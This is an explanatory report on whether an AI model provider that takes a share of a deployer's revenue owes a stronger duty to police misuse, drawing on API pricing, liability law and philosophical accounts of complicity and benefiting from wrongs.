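# Revenue sharing with AI deployers and the provider's duty to police use

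## What is being asked, and which terms does the answer need?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop AI models and sell other businesses access to them. A business builds an application on the model, such as a homework tutor, a legal search tool, or a chatbot with a personality, and offers it to the public, often under a brand that doesn't identify the model's developer. The company that develops the model is the *provider*, and the company that builds the application is the *deployer*. The deployer's software sends requests to the provider's model and receives answers through an interface called an API. The provider may charge by the amount of text the model processes, charge a flat fee, or take a percentage of the application's revenue.

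That percentage, a *revenue share*, ties the provider's income to the deployer's. When the application earns money from people who use it to hurt others, the provider receives some of that money. Does this give the provider a stronger moral or legal duty to watch for the misuse and stop it than it would have under a different pricing model?

### From the provider to the person harmed

Penpal, an invented deployer, helps illustrate the positions. It is a companion app whose subscribers pay $10 a month to chat with a character whose name, history and manner they design. Penpal has no model of its own, so it adds instructions to each message and sends both to a provider's model, which writes the reply. Most subscribers want company. A few model their character on a real person. One man gives his character a former colleague's name, job and turns of phrase, steers it into sexual conversation,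 and posts the transcripts online as though she had written them. She has never heard of Penpal or the provider.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same chain, in which the colleague would be the "recipient", someone who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. The developer of a model knows its limits and its known ways of failing, but not how people will use it. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able, yet they fit the model to the setting where the harm happens. Users know their own purposes but may know nothing of flaws introduced earlier in the chain. Since nobody sees or controls the whole chain, Reed and colleagues conclude that placing every obligation on one party would make it answer for things beyond its knowledge and control. (Microsoft, itself a seller of AI services, funded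 the research.) Reed and colleagues worry mainly about the firm whose AI does something the firm never wanted, whereas Penpal's subscriber got exactly what he wanted. When misuse is deliberate, the user is clearly at fault, and the hard question is what to expect of the two companies that supplied the AI.

Real chains can be longer and more complex. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) treats them as networks in which one flawed model update can spread to many products downstream. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on interviews with engineers by the researchers Widder and Nafus to describe how splitting work into modules may lead people to accept responsibility only for the component they directly control and ignore harm elsewhere. Penpal can then blame the model while the provider blames Penpal, and neither helps the colleague.

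The EU's AI Act, the main European statute, uses "provider" and "deployer" for different parties than this report does. Reed and colleagues note that the Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider" and the person or firm that puts the system to use, whom they call the user, its "deployer". The Act also treats a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider, so a deployer in this report's sense can be a provider under the Act. Anthropic calls deployers "operators".

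Providers set rules for the whole chain in a *usage policy*, the part of the contract that lists what nobody may do with the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds both the businesses that build products on its model, Claude, and the end users of those products. It forbids harassment, impersonating real people to mislead others, and erotic chats of any kind, and Anthropic may respond to a suspected breach with anything from a warning to cutting off access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also forbid harassment and impersonation, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access. The man with the transcripts did something that both policies forbid. But a breach of policy need not wrong anybody. A subscriber who has an erotic chat with a wholly imaginary character breaks Anthropic's rules without obviously injuring any third party. A duty to police is worth arguing about because of the conduct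 that does wrong someone.

The contracts also assign responsibility to downstream companies. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what end users do through its application. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, describes Anthropic as "ultimately responsible" for Claude but also says operators take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. Those two statements are compatible, but they leave the colleague's position open, because a contract settles what the provider and Penpal owe each other, and she signed nothing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that listing a downstream company as the owner in a proposed register of who owns which part of an AI system does not by itself transfer responsibility for layers the company cannot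 control.

### Blame, compensation and watching

Once the transcripts are online, people may ask whether the provider is to blame for what happened, whether it must pay the colleague for the harm, and whether it must look for other users doing the same. These questions are easy to confuse, but an answer to one does not settle the others.

A delivery company may have to pay when its driver injures a pedestrian, even if it chose and trained the driver with care and so is not to blame. A company can also behave badly and not have to pay, because a statute protects it from suit. A duty to watch for danger can exist before any harm has occurred. A swimming pool needs a lifeguard before anyone has drowned, and a lifeguard who doesn't watch the water fails in that duty even on a day when nothing goes wrong.

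A *duty to police* is a duty to look for misuse by deployers and their users and to act on what turns up. Suspending an account after a victim writes in meets a duty to respond, but a duty to police also requires the provider to have been looking for misuse already. Providers do some of this now. Anthropic has a team that monitors for breaches of its policy, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* encourages developers to attach an identifier to their requests so that misuse can be traced to a single end user. These voluntary practices do not show that providers have a duty to police, much less that the duty depends on how a provider earns its money.

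The difference matters for revenue sharing. If the provider takes 20 percent of Penpal's income, it receives $2 of the man's monthly subscription. Giving up that $2 would remove the provider's gain, but it would hardly compensate the colleague and would not help the provider find other users like him.

### Changing only the form of payment

The main question is whether a provider that takes a revenue share has a stronger duty to look for misuse and act on it than one that charges a *usage-based fee*, a price that rises with the amount of text the model processes. In this comparison, both providers know the same things about Penpal's users, have the same power to stop them, and supply the same model, which contributes equally to whatever goes wrong.

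The comparison has to be this strict because real contracts differ in many ways at once. A provider that shares revenue may also work closely with the deployer, see its accounts and have a say in its product. If such a provider seems to have a stronger duty to police use, the reason might be this closeness rather than the revenue share. The total payment should also stay the same, or else the comparison is between a large profit and a small one.

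One of four reasons to think the answer might be yes is that a share of revenue makes the provider a participant. A landlord who charges a nightclub a fixed rent is a supplier, but one who takes a tenth of the bar's income looks more like a partner, and people expect partners to answer for the business. However, receiving money may not be a way of taking part. The provider runs the same model on the same requests whether it charges a fixed fee or takes a share, and only the billing differs.

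Or perhaps the money is tainted, which could trouble even a provider that took no part in the wrong, simply because it holds the proceeds. But a usage-based fee comes out of the same subscriptions. Suppose Penpal has 100,000 subscribers and takes in $1 million a month, of which the provider receives $200,000 under either contract. Suppose also that 2,000 subscribers misuse the app, and that each of them generates five times as much text as an ordinary subscriber. With a 20 percent share, the provider gets $4,000 from the misusers' subscriptions. With the usage-based fee, the misusers account for about 9 percent of the text, so the provider gets roughly $18,500 from them, more than four times as much. (If Penpal had sold the misusers an expensive "unrestricted" tier, the share would have risen with the price and the usage-based fee would not.) Anyone who objects to revenue sharing because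 the money is tainted therefore has to explain why a percentage of revenue is tainted when a usage-based fee that brings in more from the same misuse is not.

The third reason is that a revenue share gives the provider knowledge and control. To collect a percentage, a provider needs sales figures, and it will probably want a right to inspect the deployer's books. This reason doesn't apply in the strict comparison, which assumes that both providers know and control the same things. Without that assumption, its force depends largely on whether revenue-sharing contracts in fact give providers more information and power, and of a kind that would help them police use. A sales report can show that 100,000 people paid, for example, but not what any of them typed.

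Finally, the share may change the provider's incentives. A company that gains whenever Penpal grows has a motive to overlook misconduct by paying subscribers, and a duty to police use might counter that motive. But the company also has a motive to protect an application whose success it shares. An economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows how much can depend on who bears the losses from failure. In the model, one provider serves several competing firms, and all of them can invest in making the AI safer. It assumes that only the firms suffer when something goes wrong, while the provider faces neither liability nor loss of reputation. The firms may still pay the provider for additional safety training because safer AI saves them money. In such a market, an injury like the colleague's would count only to the extent that it harmed Penpal.

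Each of the four reasons needs its own test, since an objection that defeats one may not affect the others. Unlike the other three, the argument from incentives does not depend on the provider having done anything wrong. It could therefore support a duty even for a blameless provider, as long as the duty made people safer.

### The legal terms

*Secondary liability* is lawyers' general term for responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed directly. Dietrich and Ridge write in *Accessories in Private Law* that when one person commits a civil wrong, the law may sometimes hold others liable for its consequences even though they did not satisfy all the elements of the wrong. In the Penpal case, the man who posted the transcripts is the direct wrongdoer, and any secondary liability would fall on Penpal or the provider.

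US copyright law has two well-developed forms of liability for another's infringement. Digital Law Online's *Indirect Infringement* points out that both came from the courts and neither appears in the Copyright Act of 1976. *Contributory liability* falls on someone who intentionally causes or helps another's infringement. *Vicarious liability* rests on the defendant's relationship with the infringer. According to the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, it requires the right and ability to supervise or control the infringing conduct and a direct financial benefit from it. The defendant need not have known of the infringement. Because the source of the defendant's income is part of this test, copyright is the natural place to look for a rule about revenue shares, though what counts as a "direct" benefit is harder to settle.

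Outside copyright, the closest concept to contributory liability is *aiding and abetting*, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing. Because this requires knowledge, a provider that doesn't know what the man is doing is in a very different position from one that has read the transcripts and keeps serving him.

*Strict liability* is liability without fault, so the claimant does not have to show that the defendant was careless or meant any harm. It can overlap with secondary liability, as when the delivery company is liable for its driver, but it does not require anyone else's wrong. For example, a manufacturer may be strictly liable for a defect in its own product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this liability to makers of defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Such a claim against a model provider would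 concern defects in the model, and the claimant would not have to prove that the provider joined in a user's wrong.

One American statute, *Section 230*, can stop a claim before a court reaches any of this. Its text, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. (The statute uses "provider" more broadly than this report does, to cover any service that gives many users access to a server. That could include Penpal as well as the model's developer.) The statute does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it is no defence to a copyright claim. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, which removes one reason not to police use. Nothing in its wording depends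 on how a service earns money.

Courts have not settled whether the shield covers text written by an AI model. It protects a service only from liability for information that comes from someone else, and the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a source of it. The man supplied the colleague's name and the prompts, but the model composed the sentences. In *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, found respectable arguments on both sides and no court decision on the point. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that lower courts have since reached varying conclusions. Another firm, Quinn Emanuel, finds that the shield remains strong against claims that treat a service as a publisher, but that some claims about a system's design or safety features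 have gone ahead. Even if a provider loses the shield, the colleague would still have to prove her underlying claim.

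## How are AI model providers paid?

Most deployers pay for a model by the amount they use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all set their API prices this way, so two deployers that use the same amount of a model pay the same, however much each earns from the output. Charging a percentage of the deployer's revenue is so far mostly an idea that executives have discussed in public. The closest documented example, which comes from a lawsuit, is payments to Meta from the companies that host its models.

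### Paying by the token

Providers measure use in *tokens*, units of text that are often pieces of words. Google estimates that a token is about four characters. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the number of input, cached input and output tokens by their separate rates and adding the results. Input is everything the deployer's software sends. Output is everything the model writes, which on Google's price list includes the reasoning it produces before answering. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and kept, so reusing it costs much less. Deployers can also pay half price by submitting many requests together in a *batch* and accepting slower answers.

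The rates below are in dollars per million tokens. They come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and, for OpenAI's newest large model, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Batch (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $4 / $20 |
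| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $4 / $20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $2 / $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1 / $5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic), shorter prompts | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.05 / $0.25 |

The most expensive models here cost 80 times as much as the cheapest, and prices change quickly. Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output on Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same prices for an earlier version of OpenAI's model. By contrast, the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon doubled when a promotional credit ended on 30 November 2026, and deployers have since paid the full $4 and $20.

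Penpal shows how the categories combine. It sends the character's description and the conversation so far with each new message, because the model needs them to reply in character. Suppose the input totals 6,000 tokens, of which 5,500 are already in the cache, and the reply is 200 tokens. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the new input costs $0.001, the cached input $0.00055 and the reply $0.002, for a total of $0.00355, excluding a small charge for adding text to the cache. Without the cache, the same reply would cost $0.014. A subscriber who sends 400 such messages a month uses about $1.42 of the $10 subscription.

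The bill therefore rises only with the number and length of the messages. When the man in the earlier example chats with his imitation of a former colleague, the provider earns as much as it would from a harmless conversation of the same length.

Providers charge extra for some features, but these charges also depend on use. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 for every 1,000 web searches a model makes, and Google charges $14 per 1,000 after the first 5,000 each month. Anthropic adds 10 percent if the processing has to stay in the United States, and doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for faster answers.

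A provider can also benefit without charging. Google lets developers of small projects use some models for free and uses the content they send to improve its products. If a duty to police use arose only from receiving money, Google would have no duty to police applications on this free tier, however much harm their users did.

### Reserved capacity and flat fees

A deployer with steady traffic can pay for capacity in advance. Google Cloud sells this in units that each guarantee a certain amount of processing per second. One unit costs about $1,200 for a single week, or $2,000 a month with a one-year commitment. In Google's example, a customer who needs ten answers a second from an older model must buy 17 units, which cost $20,400 for one week or $34,000 a month on the yearly plan. Anthropic publishes no comparable price list for large customers, though its sales staff negotiate discounts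 with some of them.

When a deployer reserves capacity, its payments depend less on use. Once Penpal has committed to a year, the provider earns the same from it however much subscribers chat, at least until they fill the capacity. If the provider bans a thousand of them in March, its income from Penpal doesn't change until the contract comes up for renewal.

Under a *flat licence*, the deployer pays a fixed sum for a period and uses the model as much as it likes. Providers' public prices are based on usage, so a deployer that wanted a flat licence would have to negotiate one. A consumer's monthly chatbot subscription is also a flat fee, but it pays for the provider's own application and involves no deployer.

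### Cloud companies and the Llama payments

Penpal may never deal directly with the model's developer, because large cloud companies resell access to models, often at the developer's own price. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the model at $8 and $40 on both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, the same prices OpenAI charges, with a 10 percent surcharge for some regional versions.

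Anthropic's models are sold through cloud companies in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, and in one of the two versions on Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the service and bills the customer. In the other arrangement, Anthropic runs the service, counts the tokens and reports the charge every hour to the cloud company's marketplace, which adds it to the customer's invoice. The price list doesn't show how much the cloud company keeps. But if the deployer pays the same price either way, any cut for the cloud company reduces what the developer receives. Some of the money from Penpal's misusers may then go to a company that neither built the model nor designed the app. An argument that the developer is responsible because it takes this money would also apply to the cloud company.

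With Meta's Llama models, the payments go in the other direction. Meta lets other companies download Llama and run it on their own computers, and some sell access to it. In March 2025 the press reported on a filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit over the books Meta used to train the models. According to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Court filing reveals Meta profits from Llama AI amidst copyright lawsuit*, the filing revealed that Meta has revenue-sharing agreements with companies that host Llama.

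The entry names Amazon, Google and Nvidia among the hosts, but it is an AI-generated summary, so those names need better support. In *Order on Sealing Requests*, Vince Chhabria (2025), the judge in the case, let Meta black out its partners' names in the parties' briefs but not its estimates of revenue from generative AI. Neither document gives the percentage Meta receives. Both date from spring 2025, so they establish that Meta had such agreements then, but not whether the hosts still pay it in late 2026.

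Even if hosts do pay Meta a percentage, it is a percentage of the host's revenue, not Penpal's. Suppose Penpal runs on Llama and pays a host per token, for a total of $150,000 a month, and the host passes a tenth of that to Meta. Meta's $15,000 would double if subscribers wrote twice as much, but it wouldn't change if Penpal doubled its subscription price and kept all its subscribers. Meta would in effect be collecting a usage-based fee through the host, so anyone who thinks a percentage brings special duties has to say what it must be a percentage of.

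### Taking a part of what customers earn

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the company's current and future sources of revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). OpenAI already sold subscriptions to consumers and teams, charged for its API by usage, and supported a free tier through advertising and commerce. Friar expected licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing to follow as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy, and wrote that these would "share in the value created".

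At a panel in Davos the same month, Friar gave the example of drug discovery. The Information reported that she suggested OpenAI could take a licence to a drug that a customer discovered with its technology, and described this as a profit-sharing stake. The stake could be a *royalty*, a payment on each sale of a product. A 2 percent royalty on a drug that sells $500 million a year would bring OpenAI $10 million a year, perhaps long after the customer had stopped using the model.

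Some readers took Friar to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users discovered, which her colleague Kevin Weil denied. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports Weil as saying that large organisations had shown interest in such partnerships and OpenAI was open to them, but "that's not something we're doing today". Any future deal would be a separate agreement with a particular company and would not affect individual users. OpenAI has therefore raised the idea of royalties, but there is no signed contract to examine.

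Google Cloud charges by the hour for access to some scientific models. It charges $2 an hour per processor for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and $15 an hour for AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Customers also pay for the machines. Google began billing for this access in November 2026. The fees don't depend on how much a drug company earns from its research.

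A provider could also take a *commission*, a percentage of each sale made through its own shop or checkout. The Chinese technology writer Alan reported in *除了更贵的订阅和砍半的额度，OpenAI 想做的还是「微信」* (2026) that OpenAI launched a shop for business software at its developer conference in late September. If OpenAI takes a commission there, it has a revenue share in the full sense on those sales, much as an app store does. But a shop's owner also decides which products to stock and can remove them. Any duty to check the products might come from that power, so a shop with a commission is a poor test of whether the percentage alone creates a duty.

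### Paying for results

Of the three kinds of contract in Friar's statement, outcome-based pricing has come furthest, though it is still a trial with selected customers. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported on 30 August 2026 that OpenAI had in recent months given some major customers this option for tasks such as handling a customer-support enquiry. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* adds that OpenAI had not announced the arrangement and that the customers, terms and prices were unknown. On 7 September, Friar said that OpenAI was testing charges based on the actual results of AI applications, according to 界面's *OpenAI拟拓展芯片设计等垂直行业，并下调部分模型价格* (2026), a Chinese business report.

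OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate IT departments would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). In a survey of companies that build AI products by the investment firm ICONIQ, 23 percent used such pricing, up from 18 percent six months before (cited in Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*).

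Most of the known prices come from customer support, because people can more or less agree on when a problem is solved. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its support chatbot, Fin, resolves, and nothing for the rest. Rike and Buchanan note that Intercom originally expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, so it began at a loss. Zendesk charges roughly $1.20 to $1.50 per resolution. Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation, whether or not the customer got an answer, and later added a price of about 10 cents per action. TNW points out that the per-action price is a usage-based fee, since customers pay even for actions that fail. These firms sell finished applications, and a firm that charges its customers by result may still pay for its model by the token.

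Outcome-based pricing mainly shifts the cost of failed attempts from the customer to the seller, who has to cover it in the price of each success. Under token billing, the customer pays for failed attempts too, although Friar wrote that spending on OpenAI's API grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". (TNW mentions a developer who used $1.3 million in tokens in 30 days while running a hundred AI agents at once.)

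Outcome-based pricing is still different from a revenue share. A provider that gets $1 for each complaint its model resolves gets that dollar whether the complaint concerns a toaster or a car. The provider needs only sales figures to collect a share of revenue, but to collect for results, somebody has to check whether each task succeeded, which can mean examining the conversation. Zendesk has an AI model review conversations within 72 hours to confirm that they were resolved. An outcome-based contract may therefore give the seller much more information about what users are doing than a revenue share would.

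Checking whether a chatbot completed its task does not show whether it was misused. If a fraudster's chatbot persuades a pensioner to read out a bank code, it has completed its task, and the provider has earned its fee. Detecting the misuse would require a separate check of the same conversation. For an app like Penpal, it is also hard to say what the paid outcome would be, since nobody has agreed on when a companion has finished the job.

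### What the provider loses when misuse stops

A provider that stops forbidden use may lose income, and how much depends on the contract. Suppose Penpal still takes in $1 million a month but now pays its provider $150,000, not $200,000 as before. It could pay that as a flat fee, as 15 percent of its revenue, or as a charge of $3 per million tokens on 50 billion tokens. For simplicity, this example uses a single token rate instead of separate rates for input, cached input and output.

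Suppose that forbidden use accounts for 20 percent of Penpal's revenue, or $200,000 a month, and that Penpal loses all of it when the provider stops that use. The provider's monthly loss then depends on how much text the forbidden use generated.

| Contract | Loss if forbidden use takes 20% of tokens | Loss if it takes 35% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $0 | $0 |
| 15% revenue share | $30,000 | $30,000 |
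| $3 per million tokens | $30,000 | $52,500 |

The provider with a share loses 15 percent of the missing $200,000, or $30,000, in either case. The provider that charges by the token loses 20 or 35 percent of its $150,000 bill, which is $30,000 or $52,500. As with the heavy users in the earlier comparison, the usage-based fee gives the provider the larger stake whenever misuse accounts for more of the tokens than of the revenue. This doesn't require extreme behaviour, because if everyone pays the same subscription, the misusers reach 35 percent of the tokens by each generating a little over twice as much text as other subscribers.

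Misuse can involve very little text. Someone who asks a single question about how to poison a relative may generate a fraction of a cent in token fees, while a provider with a 15 percent share gets $1.50 of that person's subscription. The two losses would also swap if Penpal charged misusers enough to get 35 percent of its revenue from 20 percent of its tokens.

The table leaves out the cost of running the model. If each million tokens costs the provider $1 to process, ending forbidden use that takes 35 percent of the tokens saves it $17,500 a month. After this saving, a provider that charges by the token is $35,000 a month worse off, and one with a revenue share is $12,500 worse off. A provider with a flat fee is $17,500 better off, so it has a reason to remove these users even if it doesn't care what they do.

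That advantage may not outlast the contract. With Penpal's revenue down to $800,000, the flat fee would take almost 19 percent of it, and Penpal would probably ask for a lower fee at renewal. The comparison also depends on all the misusers leaving. Some might keep subscribing after the provider blocks the forbidden chats, but write less. A provider paid a share of revenue would then lose nothing from them, while one paid by the token would lose income from the first day.

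## Does profiting from another's wrong create a moral duty?

A provider has a motive to overlook misuse whether it takes a share of Penpal's revenue or charges by the token. But that motive doesn't create a duty to the colleague, and the way the provider earns its money might not create one either. One could argue that it does, either because taking a share makes the provider a participant in the wrong, or because the provider shouldn't keep the proceeds even if it took no part.

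Philosophers mostly treat benefiting from a wrong and being complicit in it as separate subjects. *Complicity* is moral responsibility for taking part in or contributing to another person's wrong. A clerk who forges a document for a fraudster as a favour is complicit but gains nothing. Someone who inherits a painting, unaware that her grandfather stole it, gains from the theft without being complicit in it. A provider could benefit from a wrong, be complicit in it, or both.

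### A share as a part in the venture

The argument from complicity goes like this:

1. Anyone who takes part in another's wrong shares responsibility for it.
2. A provider that takes a percentage of an app's revenue takes part in the app's business, while one that charges by the token merely supplies it.
3. Some of that business consists of wrongs against people like the colleague.
4. So the provider with the percentage shares responsibility for those wrongs in a way the other does not, and it must look for them and stop them.

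Few people would reject the opening premise. The contrast between partners and suppliers is harder to defend, because it depends on what counts as taking part. The conclusion also does not fully follow from the premises, because a company can take part in a business without taking part in everything its customers do. In the earlier example, 98,000 of Penpal's 100,000 subscribers did nothing wrong.

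Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* gives the argument its best chance, because Kutz requires an accomplice to have a *participatory intention*, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together, but not to have made any difference. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* illustrates this with Kutz's example of a picnic, for which one friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese. Each errand makes sense only because of the picnic. Kutz extends the idea to wrongs, writing that "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate". On this view, a man who keeps watch outside a burglary is an accomplice even if the police never come and the burglars never learn he was there.

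The provider and Penpal are working together to sell a companion app. Their revenue share can look like a participatory intention written into a contract, because both want more subscriptions, each does its part, and they divide the revenue. But the man who posts the transcripts has a separate goal, and neither company's share of his $10 depends on his humiliating anyone.

Kutz has an answer to people who describe their own part too narrowly. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that the company he works with also puts them in land mines. The engineer may dislike this, but he is still complicit because he keeps working with the company. Miriam, a pacifist, does research in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, and the military will probably use her results in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her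 work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

A provider that says it only processes text sounds rather like Miriam. But the engineer presumably earns a salary, and Kutz's verdict doesn't depend on the engineer getting a percentage of the land-mine sales. If the reasoning applies to a provider that takes a share of revenue, it also applies to one that charges by the token.

Kutz's principle may also hold too many people accountable. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, tests it on Manu, whose workmates want to play rugby in a park. He takes part by getting some picnickers to move. If he does this by shouting at them, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad, the principle seems to make his workmates accountable, although they never asked for his help. Lawford-Smith considers narrowing the principle so that participants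 are accountable for the group's common goal but not for everything each member does in pursuit of it. With that change, a provider that shares Penpal's revenue would be accountable for the app as a whole, but for the transcripts only if producing such things were part of the two companies' common goal.

Pauer-Studer objects instead that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz thinks Miriam can't sincerely maintain her narrow description of her job, but some people are very good at deceiving themselves. Pauer-Studer would ask whether the description is coherent given the practices the person has joined. That makes the revenue share somewhat relevant as evidence. A company that tells investors it shares in the value its customers create, as OpenAI's finance chief put it, will find it awkward to describe itself elsewhere as merely a seller of tokens. But sharing in that value doesn't settle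 whether the company also participates in the harm its customers cause.

### Contributing to the wrong

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that people are complicit only if they make a difference. Accomplices cause wrongs, as the main wrongdoers do, but through someone else. An offer of help that has no effect on a burglar may be wrong in itself, but it is only a failed attempt at complicity.

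Gardner sets profiting aside at the start. If a country uses slaves to build its roads, a foreign company that profits from using those roads arguably compounds the wrong. But the company isn't an accomplice in Gardner's sense, because it didn't help cause the slavery. By the same reasoning, the provider can be an accomplice to the man with the transcripts because it ran the model that wrote the sentences, but not because it profited. Both providers therefore contribute equally in the strict comparison.

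The provider may reply that Penpal would simply switch to a competitor's model if it were cut off. Gardner discusses the same excuse from an arms dealer, who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer has to justify his own sales, and he can cite the sales he prevented only if he sold in order to prevent them. A provider could therefore defend keeping Penpal on the ground that it polices use better than its competitors, but only if it keeps Penpal for that reason and not for the money.

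Gardner also thinks that merely failing to prevent a wrong can make a person complicit. Often it doesn't, because most of us are better placed to control our own conduct than other people's. How well placed someone is to prevent a wrong depends, among other things, on how much they know, what kind of wrong it is and how they are related to the wrongdoer. A revenue share might count as part of that relationship. But the provider's power to read the chats and close accounts seems far more important, and that power doesn't come from the share.

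The form of payment can contribute causally in one way that Gardner doesn't discuss. Suppose that Penpal launches by giving 10,000 people a free month. At the $1.42 of model use per subscriber calculated earlier, a provider that charges by the token would bill Penpal $14,200, which a new company may not be able to pay. A provider that takes 20 percent of revenue would charge nothing for that month, because the free subscriptions bring in no revenue. If Penpal could never have started otherwise, the revenue share helped to create the app and, indirectly, everything its users did with it. But free credits or a loan would have had the same effect, so the contribution comes from financing the launch, not from taking a percentage.

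### How much blame, and for what purpose?

Kutz and Gardner disagree about what makes someone an accomplice at all. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) is more useful for comparing two providers because it treats complicity as a matter of degree. Like Gardner, they require a contribution, but they accept a potential one. On their view, a backup assassin is complicit even if the first shot kills, because her shot would have been needed if the first gun had jammed. In a précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they distinguish complicity from full cooperation, in which everyone involved is a principal wrongdoer and bears full responsibility.

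According to Lawford-Smith's summary, blame for complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how far the accomplice is responsible for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Accomplices are responsible only if they act voluntarily and know, or should know, that the act is wrong and that they are contributing to it.

One measure of the contribution is its *centrality*. Lepora and Goodin list the ways in which the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and ask in what proportion of them the contribution would be necessary:

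centrality = probability of the ways that need the contribution ÷ probability of all the ways

Suppose the man was always going to publish fake transcripts. There was a 60 percent chance he would use Penpal and this provider's model, a 30 percent chance he would use a competing app with another model, and a 10 percent chance he would write them himself. The provider's centrality is then 60 percent. It might fall to 35 percent if competing apps were easier to find. The provider's prices affect its centrality only if they change how likely he is to use each route.

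Other measures include how close the contribution is to the wrong, whether it can be undone and whether it is repeated. The provider does badly on all three because its model writes the offending text, nobody can fully withdraw a transcript once it is online, and the service continues month after month. But it would do just as badly if it charged by the token instead of taking a share of revenue.

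The revenue share is more likely to matter to whether the parties share a purpose. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who help make a wrongful plan from people who only carry it out. One scientist may help plan a nuclear bomb while another does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but working only for pay suggests that the second scientist may not care about the bomb. A fee can therefore be evidence that the parties do *not* share a purpose. The question is whether the same is true of a percentage of revenue.

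The provider's position would be different if its revenue depended on the wrong succeeding. A deployer's chatbot might persuade pensioners to transfer their savings to a fake investment fund, so that all the deployer's revenue is stolen. A provider that knows this and charges by the token is complicit, but it earns the same from a conversation of a given length whether or not the pensioner pays. A provider that knowingly takes 20 percent of the revenue earns money only when the fraud works. It therefore shares the fraudster's interest in each theft, and criminal courts sometimes treat such a stake in the venture as evidence of intent.

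The man, by contrast, pays Penpal $10 whether or not his transcripts humiliate anyone, so receiving 20 percent of his subscription gives the provider an interest in keeping him as a subscriber but not in whether he humiliates anyone. The case would be closer to the fraud if Penpal sold an expensive tier for imitating real people and the provider negotiated a share of that revenue, knowing what the tier was for. A usage policy that forbids harassment counts in the provider's favour, although Lepora and Goodin regard disapproval of wrongdoing as only the moral default.

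Taking a percentage of a deployer's revenue can be evidence of a shared purpose only when the provider knows what the revenue comes from and the revenue depends on the wrong. If a minority of users abuse an ordinary app, the percentage looks much more like a price for the provider's service.

### Gaining from a wrong without taking part

The argument from benefit applies even to people who did nothing to cause the wrong. Its best-known defender is the political theorist Daniel Butt. In Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice*, four people live on an island where each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the other three work five hours a day, enough to grow 200 each. One of these three secretly diverts an underground river, hoping to water her own land at her neighbours' expense, but the diversion goes wrong. Her crop fails and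 so does the second's, while the third harvests 400 kilos. The culprit then kills herself, and the neighbour with no crop will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos.

Butt thinks the neighbour with the surprise harvest should compensate the victim, even though the hard worker is best able to help. His reason is that the neighbour's extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined the victim. She did nothing to earn the extra harvest, although she did nothing wrong.

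Butt's reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. A wrong has left its victim worse off and somebody else better off.
2. To condemn the wrong sincerely is to want its effects undone where possible.
3. The beneficiary can help to undo them by handing over the gain, and will be no worse off than if the wrong had never happened.
4. To condemn the wrong and keep the gain is therefore inconsistent.
5. So if the wrongdoer can't or won't compensate the victim, the beneficiary should, up to the amount of the gain.

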